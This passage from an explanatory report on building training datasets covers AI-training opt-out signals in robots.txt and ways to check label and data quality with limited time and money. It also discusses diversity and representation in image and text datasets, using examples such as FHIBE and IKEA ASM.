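Late bans may not account for all 313,920 images. The researchers checked the robots.txt of the server hosting each image, but Common Crawl only needed access to the page containing the link. An image server could have banned CCBot from the beginning, and the link would still have entered the archive.

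CommonPool's download script doesn't check whether a site has banned crawlers. Suppose a blogging service that hosts a photograph listed in CommonPool banned all AI crawlers in 2024. Common Crawl would stop visiting the site, but its older snapshots and the photograph's row in CommonPool's table would remain. Anyone who ran the script in 2026 would still get the picture. To respect the ban, users would have to check robots.txt on the day they download, or CommonPool's creators would have to keep removing rows for sites that ban crawlers.

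People can also opt out of a dataset directly. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, works with a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search for their material and have it removed. Hong and colleagues doubt that this is meaningful consent, because people must first suspect that they are in a dataset and then search it for their material.

### Attempts at a common signal

Refusals are scattered over captions, image files, watermarks, terms and robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues call for one recognised way to say whether people may use a work to train models. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on something similar for nearly two years. Its AI Preferences group is writing one document that defines the possible preferences and another that explains how to state them in robots.txt and elsewhere.

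The work has been slow. By March 2026 an attempt to finish the drafts had failed for lack of consensus, and the IETF group's chairs wanted to cut back the contentious terms, according to notes from its meeting that month. The group had planned to send the definitions on for publication in August 2026, according to the page for *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025). But that month's version of the draft carried a warning that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

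*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has since nearly agreed on what counts as AI training and, after more heated argument, on what counts as search. The group is still divided over what happens after training, such as when a chatbot looks up a web page to answer a question.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a simpler signal without waiting for the group to finish. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that owners write an ordinary robots.txt group but put a purpose where the crawler's name would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

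```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines disallow AI training on everything except the press kit, for every company that supports the signal. The signal uses a group with an unfamiliar name because crawlers can already read such groups. A new kind of line, such as "no AI training", would have no effect on Google's software, which skips any kind of line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise.

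Kelley works at Anthropic. The proposal is an individual submission, which anyone may make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Cooper thinks the lack of endorsement may hardly matter, because the signal could become the standard in practice if the largest companies follow it and enough site owners adopt it.

By the end of October, none of the four companies had said it was already reading the signal. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises to support the signal "in the coming months". Anthropic has begun work on supporting it but has not given a date.

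Site owners will have to add the new lines themselves. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an existing rule doesn't count as the shared signal, even if it uses an asterisk to ban every crawler. Google will also use the lines to keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, which is a broader use than their name suggests. Cooper regrets that the proposal has no matching signal for search, since many owners would like to allow search but refuse training.

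The signal also changes what robots.txt is for. Eight days before the announcement, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on a Google video explaining that robots.txt covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards. A preference about training is useful only if somebody passes it on with the content, but CommonPool's table has no column for such a preference.

Machine-readable licences would be another way to attach a preference to a work. Lee and colleagues mention a recent example, Humans Commons, but say that few people have adopted it and that there is no agreement on which competing scheme to follow.

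All of these signals depend on goodwill or outside pressure. The IETF group is not building a way to enforce them, and OpenAI calls its own support voluntary. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following machine-readable preferences, and Cooper says most of the largest American and European developers have signed. How well crawlers currently obey the signals is disputed. Hong and colleagues mention accusations that AI crawlers ignore robots.txt, but these accusations don't establish how often that happens.

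The promises of October 2026 also come from four large companies, not from the university teams and non-profit organisations that make most public datasets. A research group could follow the new signal too, but it would have to add the check to its own download script. The photographer who posted the picture of the woman in the rain may have no say, because the blogging service usually controls the site's robots.txt.

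## Checking data quality with limited time and money

After the download, the three researchers have 5,000 street photographs but don't know how many are usable. To find out, they first have to decide what makes a photograph usable, and dataset creators don't agree on that.

### What creators mean by quality

The dataset creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed used "quality" to mean several things. They wanted data that matched the people or things it represented, was complete, consistent and relevant to the project, and contained no duplicates or blurred or nonsensical items. These aims can conflict. For example, a pedestrian detector needs to be trained on images like a blurred photograph of a wet crossing at night, but removing blurred items would exclude them.

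A longer list of quality criteria doesn't make it easier for a team with one week to decide what to check. In *What Makes a High-Quality Training Dataset for Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew 18 characteristics of good data from interviews with 13 professionals, then asked 219 practitioners in 23 countries to rate them. The practitioners rated 13 of the 18 highly, so the ratings don't narrow the list much.

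Research on information systems in the 1990s defined data quality as fitness for use, so the same data can be good enough for one task and useless for another. Gopinath and colleagues found practitioners applying this idea more narrowly, by asking whether the data support a particular claim about a system. One interviewee works with records of car crashes. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a team can study 10,000 accurate records and still be "lacking the 10% most important crashes". By the interviewee's estimate, those account for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. The records might support a claim about minor collisions, but not one about deaths.

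### Duplicates, distributions and reading by hand

Removing duplicates is usually the cheapest check. A program can find exact copies quickly by comparing hashes. Finding copies that have been resized or saved again requires software that compares their contents, and someone has to decide how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. Duplicates give one item extra weight in training, and the same photograph can end up in both the training and test sets without anyone noticing.

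The next step is a sanity check, which compares the data with what the team expected. Orr and Crawford pass on a list by Polyzotis and colleagues (2018): numbers should fall in the expected range, categories should occur about as often as expected, and every important feature should have enough examples. The three researchers might look for boxes that extend beyond the edge of the picture, or count photographs by month. If four fifths of the photographs come from July, the model will train on few pictures of rain. Charts help because they make a strange spike easy to see, even if nobody thought to test for it.

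Inspecting samples by hand can reveal unexpected faults. While the WorldStrat team was assembling satellite photographs, Oršolić looked through them and noticed black bars across some. The cause was a mismatch in the metadata between two coordinate systems. His colleague Cornebise said that looking through the data by hand had been a "massive debugger several times".

The WorldStrat team could repair the images fairly easily because they had decided at the start to release the code that builds the dataset along with the data. When they found an error, they corrected the code and ran it again, which Oršolić said had saved them a few times. By contrast, Camacho-Collados recalled that the Words in Context team had done a lot of work when they suddenly had to start again, and that the process was hard to recreate. Rebuilding a dataset from code still depends on the sources staying available.

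### When labellers disagree

Labels need a separate check, because a sharp photograph can have a box around the wrong thing. The usual method is to give the same items to two people and see how often they agree. But raw agreement can be misleading. If almost every photograph contains a pedestrian, two labellers who answer "yes" without looking will still agree.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers achieved:

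kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers look at 200 photographs and each says that about 82 per cent contain a pedestrian. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would both have said yes to about 67 per cent of the photographs and no to about 3 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.70. They actually agree on 170 photographs, or 0.85. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.5, which means they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed on 30 more photographs than the 140 expected by chance, out of a possible 60 more.

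A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If only half the photographs had contained pedestrians, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.7. A team can therefore mislead readers if it quotes kappa alone or compares it across datasets with different mixtures of answers.

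Agreement may be low because a labeller was careless, because the instructions don't mention posters, or because the question has no single answer. If the researchers asked whether a crossing looks safe, an eighty-year-old with a stick and a twenty-year-old runner might answer differently, and both would be right about their own case. Similarly, Gopinath and colleagues found that engineers who train cars on recordings of human drivers must judge whether the driving was good enough to imitate.

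If labellers disagree because of carelessness or bad instructions, the team can retrain them or rewrite the instructions. If they disagree because their opinions differ, pushing them towards one answer raises kappa but throws away information. Taking the majority answer also loses that information. Keeping every labeller's answer costs almost nothing once the team has paid for them, and lets users see where people differ.

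High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either. Two careful people who follow the same mistaken instruction will put a box around every poster.

### What a clean sample can prove

A team can learn about a whole dataset by reading a random sample, but less than many people would expect. Suppose one item in a thousand is faulty. The chance that 3,000 random items are all sound is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.05. So someone who reads 3,000 items without finding a fault can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a reader who finds no faults can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of items read.

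If someone checks 3,000 randomly chosen items and finds no faults, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the dataset's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. At ten seconds an item, this takes a little over eight hours. But in a dataset the size of CommonPool, with 12.8 billion items, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 12.8 million faulty items. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require checking three million items without finding a fault, which is about four years' full-time work, and there could still be 12,800 faulty items.

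Many checks are much smaller than this. One practitioner at Google told Qian and colleagues, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Finding no errors in ten random items is consistent with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. The first ten items in a file also aren't a random sample, because files are often sorted by source or date.

Another check is to read the texts that a filter scored highest and lowest. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes doing this with the top 25 and bottom 25. This can catch a filter that is badly wrong, but neither group covers the texts near the cut-off, where most of the doubtful decisions are. The researchers also trained a model on the filtered text and measured its performance.

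Random samples also reveal little about rare items. If one street photograph in a thousand shows someone in a wheelchair, a sample of 3,000 will include about three such photographs. Labellers could have missed half the wheelchair users in the dataset without any of those errors appearing in the sample. A team that cares about a small group has to search for examples of it and check them separately.

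### Difficult items and wrong ones

Since people can't check every item, some teams use a model to choose which ones they check. An engineer in the car industry described the method to Gopinath and colleagues. The team trains a first model on the labelled data, runs it over the same data, and looks for items where the model's output is far from the label. People redo these labels because a large gap suggests an error. This can find mistakes that a script would miss, such as a lane marking in the wrong place in a laser scan.

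A model that checks the labels it was trained on can miss mistakes that the labellers share. If every labeller wrongly put boxes around posters, the model will do so too, and its predictions will match the labels.

The WinoGrande team looked for difficult items for a different reason. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. Paid contributors had written many questions that were easy or very similar to each other, so the team made a filter to remove them. Bhagavatula told Orr and Crawford that making the dataset harder lowered its quality, because the filter selected difficult questions and "noisy examples tend to be hard, because they are noise".

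If the answer key for a question is wrong, even a model that understands the question will be marked wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 questions have wrong keys, and a filter keeps the 3,000 on which models do worst. It could easily keep all 300, and the share of wrong keys would rise from 3 to 10 per cent. A model's score on the finished benchmark would then partly reflect these mistakes.

Difficulty can be a sign of error, as the car engineers treated it, or of value, as the WinoGrande team did. Usually someone has to read the item to find out which. Reading the 3,000 questions left after filtering by difficulty is less work than reading all 10,000.

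### Who has time to look

These checks are simple enough for most teams to do. The creators' accounts suggest that teams skip them mainly because nobody has time for them or sees them as their job.

Nagel, working alone on Common Crawl's data, told Orr and Crawford that the quality was often lower than he would have liked, and that he tried to improve the next crawl instead of cleaning earlier ones. This is a reasonable way to use one engineer's time, but it leaves the faults in the old snapshots, and CommonPool's creators drew on eight years of those snapshots.

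The C4 team was larger, but nobody in it was responsible for the dataset. One member said they wanted to find "the fastest way to satisfy these constraints". A separate data team doesn't always solve the problem. Model builders at Google told Qian and colleagues that they assumed the data team had fixed everything, and that they looked at the data only if the trained model behaved strangely.

Deadlines make data problems harder to fix. If a team finds black bars in its images a week before a submission date, it may have to choose between submitting with the flawed images and repairing them for the next conference.

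Careful checking also does little for a researcher's career and might make a dataset harder to publish. Wang, who worked on the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, said that data work is "broadly undervalued". Zamir, who worked on UCF101 and Taskonomy, thought that disclosing a dataset's flaws could get a paper rejected, because reviewers would copy the list of limitations into their reviews.

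In their 2021 study of high-stakes uses of AI, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues named the problem "data cascades", in which undervalued work on data leads to failures later, in the finished model. Researchers still cite the study as the standard account of the problem.

Gopinath and colleagues' interviews from 2026 suggest that better-organised teams have cascades too. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data later caused a directional bias in a car's driving. By then the fault was hard to trace, because a trained model contains no record of which examples produced a behaviour. Giving data work more credit would help reduce neglect, but it wouldn't make such faults easier to trace.

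### Trusting reputation and size

Creators who can't check a dataset look for other reasons to trust it. TweetEval's creators took publication as a sign of quality, and Wang described highly cited benchmarks as "implicitly community vetted".

A high citation count shows that many people have heard of a dataset, but a dataset can be published and cited without anyone opening the data. Reviewers judge the paper and seldom have time to read thousands of items. Zamir explained that reviewers also expect a new model to be tested on the same benchmarks as earlier ones, so researchers keep using and citing a benchmark after they know it is flawed or outdated.

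A very large dataset can compensate for random errors, but not for consistent ones. If one label in twenty is wrong at random, more data still makes the correct pattern clearer, because the errors don't all favour the same wrong answer. But if the instructions mistakenly tell labellers to draw boxes around people on posters, a model trained on five million photographs will learn the mistake more thoroughly than one trained on 5,000.

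Experiments also show that removing bad text can help even when there is plenty of data. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on different shares of a huge web collection, keeping only the pages that a quality filter scored highest. Each share was large enough to train on without repeating any text. The models generally did better on school science questions when the share was smaller.

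### Which measures predict a better model

Their filter was a classifier, which is now a standard tool for selecting text. A team collects a small set of writing it considers good and trains a program to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The program then scores every page, and the team keeps the highest-scoring ones, which presumably resemble the good set.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that, with several of the good sets they tried, models trained on the pages the filter scored highest got better at answering test questions but worse at predicting the good set's own text. This happens because the score rises with how likely a page is in the good set divided by how likely it is in the web collection. A page can therefore score well largely by being unlike ordinary web text. The filter works mostly by removing bad pages, which is useful, but its score doesn't measure how good the remaining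 pages are.

Style can also affect the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three classifiers for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the pages failed a cut-off of 3 in their original form but passed after rewriting. Some of these pages may deserve to pass, since a clearer page can teach more. The researchers also admit that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies.

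Part of the trouble comes from the training labels, which for classifiers of this kind are scores given by a larger language model. In one test, the larger model was Llama 3.1 70B, and three master's students rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. Newer models may also grade differently.

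A model trained on filtered data may also do well on tests partly because the filter selected text that contains the answers. *Gaperon (2025)*, which presents a set of French and English language models, argues that one widely used classifier increases the share of leaked test questions in the training data. That classifier favours text that looks like questions and instructions, as many tests do.

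Different definitions of quality can also lead to different results. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares two classifiers for filtering German web text. The classifier based on a general idea of good answers produced a better model, while the one based on textbook quality produced a model no better than one trained on unfiltered text.

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *DataPrep-Bench*. They trained three models on each dataset from pools of candidates in six subjects, then checked whether 18 quality measures had predicted the results. No measure was reliable in every subject. The best predictor in finance was almost useless in mathematics and science. For some measures, higher scores went with better results in some subjects or models and worse results in others, so a team that followed them would have picked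 the worse data in some cases.

The researchers' own measure, which compares a dataset with a reference collection for the subject, performed best overall. It turns each text into a list of numbers, adds the average similarity between texts within the dataset to the average within the reference collection, and subtracts twice the average between the two. A smaller result means a closer match. The measure's correlation with model performance averaged more than 0.7 in mathematics, science and medicine, but it was weak in finance and law, where only one of the eight candidate datasets was relevant to each subject and there was little to rank. The measure fits the old idea of fitness for use because it can score a dataset only for a specified purpose.

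Liang and colleagues also tested data that seemed likely to help. They had language models turn textbooks into questions and answers in twelve ways, and added the results to a general training set. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, all twelve methods raised the average score in finance from 15.1 to at least 27.4, but lowered the average score in science from 13.2 to 9.3 or less.

Selecting individual items by quality can upset the balance of tasks in a dataset. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had a language model grade the items in two collections that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. From a sample of 200,000 items, they kept about the best 80,000. Requests for information fell to 12 per cent of the total, from 20 and 25 per cent in the two sources, and a model trained on the selection was worse at writing code than models trained on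 either source. Adding back about 3,000 slightly lower-graded items from the kinds of task that had become scarce repaired most of the damage. A full-size version made this way was 14 per cent smaller than the smaller source, and a model trained on it scored higher on average than models trained on either source, though only 0.2 points above the better one.

The most direct test is to train a small model on each candidate dataset and see which does best. *DataDecide* (2025) examines how reliable such trials are, using 25 text collections and models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some results for the largest models could be predicted with much less computation than others. Small trials were a good guide to scores on general knowledge and school science, but scores on questions about social situations were hard to predict at any size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance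 of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that the smallest models often do no better than guessing on the usual tests, so their ranking may be mostly chance. How well they predict ordinary text is also a poor guide.

A team can also use a trial to learn which dataset gives the higher score, but not whether the labels are right or which people are missing. The three researchers could choose the better of two sets of photographs this way and still have hardly any taken in the rain.

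### What paying for the data would cost

Teams that scrape the web spend little on data, so any spending on checks looks like an extra. In Sony's project, by contrast, quality checks, legal services and a data platform together cost more than the photographs.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, each model's text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The text would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

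These estimates are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing. On the other hand, web authors wrote most of the text for their own reasons, and a company that had to pay by the word would surely use fewer words. The figures are better read as a measure of the labour developers get for free than as a price anyone would pay. Kandpal and Raffel use them to argue for paying authors. They calculate that doing so would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and more than the entire annual revenue at three.

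The estimate covers writing but not checking. At the same wage and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, paying people to read a trillion words once would cost about $267 million and take 69 million hours. Those figures don't include a second reader to measure agreement or any time to make corrections.

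## Diversity and representation

Careful checking can ensure that every photograph in a dataset is sharp and correctly labelled, but it doesn't add people who are missing. Dataset creators usually describe missing people, places and languages as a problem of "diversity", but they use the word to mean several different things.

For the three researchers with 5,000 street photographs, diversity could mean variety in the people shown, such as children, wheelchair users and women in headscarves. It could also mean variety in places and conditions, such as wet nights in Lagos and sunny mornings in Boston, or in languages, which matter even for pictures if the team finds them by searching captions. The labellers' backgrounds could count too. One person Zhao and colleagues interviewed got much better labels for building styles from people who knew the local architecture. Another wanted labellers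 with varied backgrounds but said that asking about them might be illegal in some countries.

Dora Zhao, who co-led those interviews, also led a review of 135 image and text datasets described as diverse. The review, *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), found that only 53 per cent came with a reason for needing diverse data. The creators used "diverse" to describe clothing, verbs, weather and even the personalities of labellers. Of two datasets with "diverse" weather, one had nine kinds of weather and the other had three.

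The researchers argue that creators should define and measure diversity instead of asserting it. They borrow their method from the social sciences, where scholars often study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. A team first defines diversity precisely, then picks something to count, such as photographs per country. Next it checks whether collecting the data again in the same way would give a similar mix, and whether the result matches the definition. A larger collection from the same source can repeat the same gaps, so size doesn't replace these steps. A model's test score is also a poor substitute, though the creators of nearly half of the datasets relied on one. The researchers admit that these steps add to the work of documentation.

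A higher diversity score doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained models to spot collapsed lungs on five selections from a Spanish hospital's chest X-rays: all the images, those of one sex, or those from one of two scanners. Most of the diversity scores they calculated for the images and patient records had little relation to how well the models did. The exception was a score that compares a selection with a reference set. Five selections are too few to establish whether diversity scores predict performance.

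One interviewee, a radiologist in training, thought the scanner was the main source of diversity, and models trained on images from one scanner did much worse. Yet adding a second scanner led to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that merely tends to accompany the right answer. For example, if a hospital used one scanner mostly for its sickest patients, a model could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

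### Why a dataset can't have everything

Suppose the three researchers want equal numbers of photographs for every combination of six skin tones, five age groups, three gender categories, five world regions, four kinds of weather, and day and night. There are 3,600 combinations, so 5,000 photographs would average fewer than two for each. Adding one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the pedestrian has a walking stick, would double the number of combinations.

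The team must also choose between matching the population and having groups of equal size. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a dataset that matches the population will have about five wheelchair users in 5,000 photographs. The team could deliberately collect 500, which would help a model learn to detect them, but the dataset would no longer show how common wheelchair users are. The right choice depends on what the data are for.

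### Disputed categories

A team has to decide what the groups are before it can count them. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021), a study of 113 computer-vision datasets, found that creators valued data that would work anywhere over data suited to a particular place or purpose. It also cites earlier research showing that creators of face datasets tend to present gender and race as natural or fixed characteristics.

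Gender and race are hard to defend as fixed categories. A dataset with only male and female labels cannot correctly label people who are neither, and a labeller who guesses gender from a photograph may guess wrong. Racial categories vary between countries and over time. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues point out that the US census, from which many datasets take their categories, has changed them repeatedly.

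Some teams label apparent skin tone instead, often with the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, because skin tone is visible. But people question the scale's reliability, and skin tone is not the same as ancestry. Xiang and colleagues found that model performance differed much more between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one.

Region labels cause similar problems, though they seem more objective. For SA-1B, a collection of 11 million images, a program inferred each picture's country from place names in its caption. The program could confuse the country of Georgia with the American state. Even a correct country label doesn't distinguish a capital city from a remote village.

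Sony's team chose pronouns over gender because pronouns are more likely to be public already, whereas gender identity can be sensitive. It chose ancestry over race because ancestry is more stable than any one country's racial categories. These choices reduce the risk of mislabelling or exposing someone, but they still sort people into groups. Without groups, a team could not find out whether its model works worse for some people than for others.

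### The IKEA Assembly case

In *The IKEA ASM Dataset*, Ben-Shabat, Yu and colleagues (2020) could not balance men and women, but they planned for other kinds of diversity. They filmed 48 people assembling two kinds of table, a TV bench and a drawer, in white, oak or black. They recorded 371 assemblies in five settings, including offices, labs and family homes, with people working both on the floor and at a table.

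Gould told Orr and Crawford that machine-learning algorithms "are lazy" and pick up the simplest signals they can. If everyone had built drawers in the office and tables in the living room, a model could have told the furniture apart from the walls alone. The team therefore filmed different people building different furniture in the same room. It also kept two of the five settings for testing, so that a model couldn't score well just by recognizing a room from its training data.

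The team had less control over who took part. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and only a quarter, about 12 of the 48, were women. The team had trouble recruiting more women.

The team then tested ready-made programs for pose estimation, which means locating a person's joints in a picture, and all of them made larger errors on women. OpenPose was off by an average of 15.3 pixels for men and 19.2 for women. It placed almost the same share of joints within 10 pixels of the right spot for both, 46.6 per cent for men and 46.9 per cent for women, so errors of more than 10 pixels were about equally common but larger for women.

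Orr and Crawford attribute this gap to the unbalanced dataset, but the imbalance can't have caused it, because the programs' developers had trained them on other collections of pictures. The team itself guessed that those collections lacked variety in clothing, such as the headscarves some Iranian participants wore.

Further training on IKEA Assembly nearly closed the gap in OpenPose's average error, to 13.8 pixels for men and 14.0 for women, even though most of the footage showed men. But the number of frames in which OpenPose found none of a woman's joints rose from one to six, and the average error excludes those frames.

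The IKEA Assembly team worried about what would happen if somebody used the data for robot arms in factories. *How Object Information Improves Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition in Assembly Tasks* (2023) has since used the dataset to develop action recognition for robots that work beside people in manufacturing.

### How an overall score hides a gap

A model's overall accuracy is each group's share of the test set multiplied by the accuracy for that group, added up:

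overall accuracy = (share of men × accuracy for men) + (share of women × accuracy for women)

Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 92 per cent of men and 76 per cent of women, and researchers test it on 120 photographs of men and 40 of women. Men make up three quarters of the test set, so the expected overall detection rate is (0.75 × 92) + (0.25 × 76), or 88 per cent. Someone who reads only that figure won't know that the detector misses almost one woman in four. Using equal numbers of men and women would make the test fairer but lower the expected rate to 84 per cent, even though the detector hadn't changed.

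Reporting results for women and men separately reveals the gap but not its exact size. With only 40 photographs, the figure for women could easily be about 13 percentage points too high or too low by chance. With 120 photographs, the figure for men is accurate to within about 5 points. Two tests of the same detector might therefore show gaps as different as 2 points and 30.

To estimate the women's figure to within 5 points, the researchers would need about 280 photographs of women, more than twice as many as they have of men. Testing a small group properly therefore takes many examples from that group, even when the team only wants to know whether there is a problem.

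### How creators cope

Recruiting people from underrepresented groups is the most direct remedy, but it is also the most expensive, and money doesn't always solve the problem. Zhao's interviewees had trouble reaching people in very small regions, and one said a team might first have to give them smartphones. Another found plenty of web pictures from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Higher pay can also attract fraud. The companies that recruited people for Sony offered more for hard-to-find groups, such as older people, which made it more tempting to submit somebody else's pictures.

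Recruitment can also harm the people a team wants to include. If the police already stop members of a minority more often than others, adding thousands of their faces to a face-recognition dataset may mostly make them easier to track. Orr and Crawford warn that collecting data for the sake of diversity can become "predatory inclusion" in such cases. Xiang and colleagues call a related problem "hypervisibility". This objection is weaker when the system helps the people it detects. For example, a crossing signal may fail to wait for wheelchair users if they are missing from the data. The team has to consider what the model will be used for, as well as which groups it works for.

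Resampling costs almost nothing, because a team only has to show the model its few examples of a rare group more often or leave out some examples of a common one. Ben-Shabat and colleagues resampled actions because each table has four legs, so their videos contained many examples of people attaching one. But repeating a photograph of one woman ten times doesn't show the model ten different women, and the model may memorise her. Leaving out photographs of men throws away data the team has already paid for. Resampling a test set with 40 women doesn't reduce uncertainty either, because it adds no new women.

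Synthetic data can add examples to a dataset without new participants. For instance, a team could ask an image generator for 500 pictures of elderly women crossing roads and specify the weather and the angle. However, a generator that has seen few such women may produce stereotypes, or the same face with different hair. One of Zhao's interviewees said that "it's still the same underlying data distribution". Cunningham and colleagues also report the criticism that synthetic pictures can be used for "diversity-washing", because they can make a dataset's statistics look good without anybody asking the community concerned what it wants.

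A team that can do none of these things can still report who and what is in the dataset. Gould advised creators to "slice the data up in different ways" and be honest about the result. The IKEA Assembly paper gives separate pose results for men and women, so readers can see the gap between them, but it doesn't say how many women took part. Reporting a distribution doesn't by itself correct an imbalance, and counting some groups requires asking sensitive questions. Sony asked people about disability and pregnancy, made those answers optional, and published only the totals.

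### What Sony's team built and found

FHIBE, Sony's benchmark, combines targeted recruitment with detailed reporting. Its participants come from 81 countries and territories. Three companies recruited them online, obtained signed consent forms and had to pay at least the local minimum wage. The median payment to people who sent pictures was 12 times that minimum. Each person could send up to ten photographs, including old ones, and pictures taken within a week of each other had to show different clothes and places.

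Sony's team collected 28,703 photographs at about $11 each but kept only 10,318, which raised the cost to $30 per picture in the finished set. It rejected thousands for poor quality or faulty paperwork, and another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person shown. These 3,848 were more likely to show older people, so removing them left even fewer pictures of a group that was already scarce. By comparison, GeoDE, a dataset of household and other objects from around the world, cost $1.08 an image, not counting the researchers' time.

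Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models, so a team can't assume that its own model has the usual weaknesses.

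The detailed labels helped explain some of the gaps. One face detector did worse on people who use he/him pronouns partly because many of them were bald. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person did worse on people who use she/her, and the researchers traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the program less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women.

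The labels also helped explain a contradiction between benchmarks. Person detectors did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in another dataset, FACET. For one detector, skin tone made no significant difference in FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body. Much of the apparent effect of skin tone probably came from how much of each person was visible.

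General-purpose models had different biases. CLIP, which matches pictures to text, matched 69 per cent of people who use he/him to a gender-neutral description, but 38 per cent of people who use she/her, as if men were the default. It was also more likely to place people of African or Asian ancestry in rural scenes.

A good result on FHIBE may overstate a model's performance, because people mostly stand near the camera and in the middle of the picture, and many models scored better on it than on scraped datasets. Combining attributes also makes its groups very small. Sorting by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer. The team compared the best and worst results only across groups with at least ten people.

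### Which regions and languages the data cover

The table compares FHIBE with three other image datasets. COCO is a widely used collection of everyday scenes, and researchers use MIAP and FACET to test models for bias. Xiang and colleagues took the figures for these three from an earlier study's estimates.

| Region | FHIBE | COCO | MIAP | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
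| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% | 42.8% | 7.7% |

FHIBE does more to fill a gap in the other three datasets than to reflect the world's population. It has about 450 images from all of Europe. It also covers poor countries unevenly, with 71.5 per cent of its images coming from countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income and only 0.3 per cent from the poorest group.

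Text datasets lean heavily towards English. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, analysed the datasets on Hugging Face in December 2025. English-only datasets made up 57 per cent of the volume of text with a language label, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30 per cent. English accounts for 18 per cent of the world's speakers and 42 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, so the public datasets are even more English than the web, the source of many of them. These figures are approximate because only about a tenth of the datasets had language labels, mostly supplied by uploaders.

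Datasets look much more diverse when measured by the number of languages they include. Wilson and colleagues found 7,934 languages, but 96 per cent appeared only in multilingual datasets. Just 306 had a dataset of their own, and 97 of those had exactly one. A dataset can also include a language but contain very little text in it. According to an older count repeated in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), mC4, a multilingual version of C4, had 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in English and 600,000 in Javanese. Tens of millions of people speak Javanese, but 600,000 tokens is only enough text for a few books.

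The largest recent attempt to widen coverage is FineWeb2, a collection of five billion web documents in more than 1,000 languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built it from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots and adjusted the filters for each language, because rules written for English can discard good text in other languages. Recognising a language can also be difficult, since language-identification software that has no label for a language either discards the text or mistakes it for another language. For Swahili, the best results came from removing almost 65 per cent of the documents that the software had labelled as Swahili.

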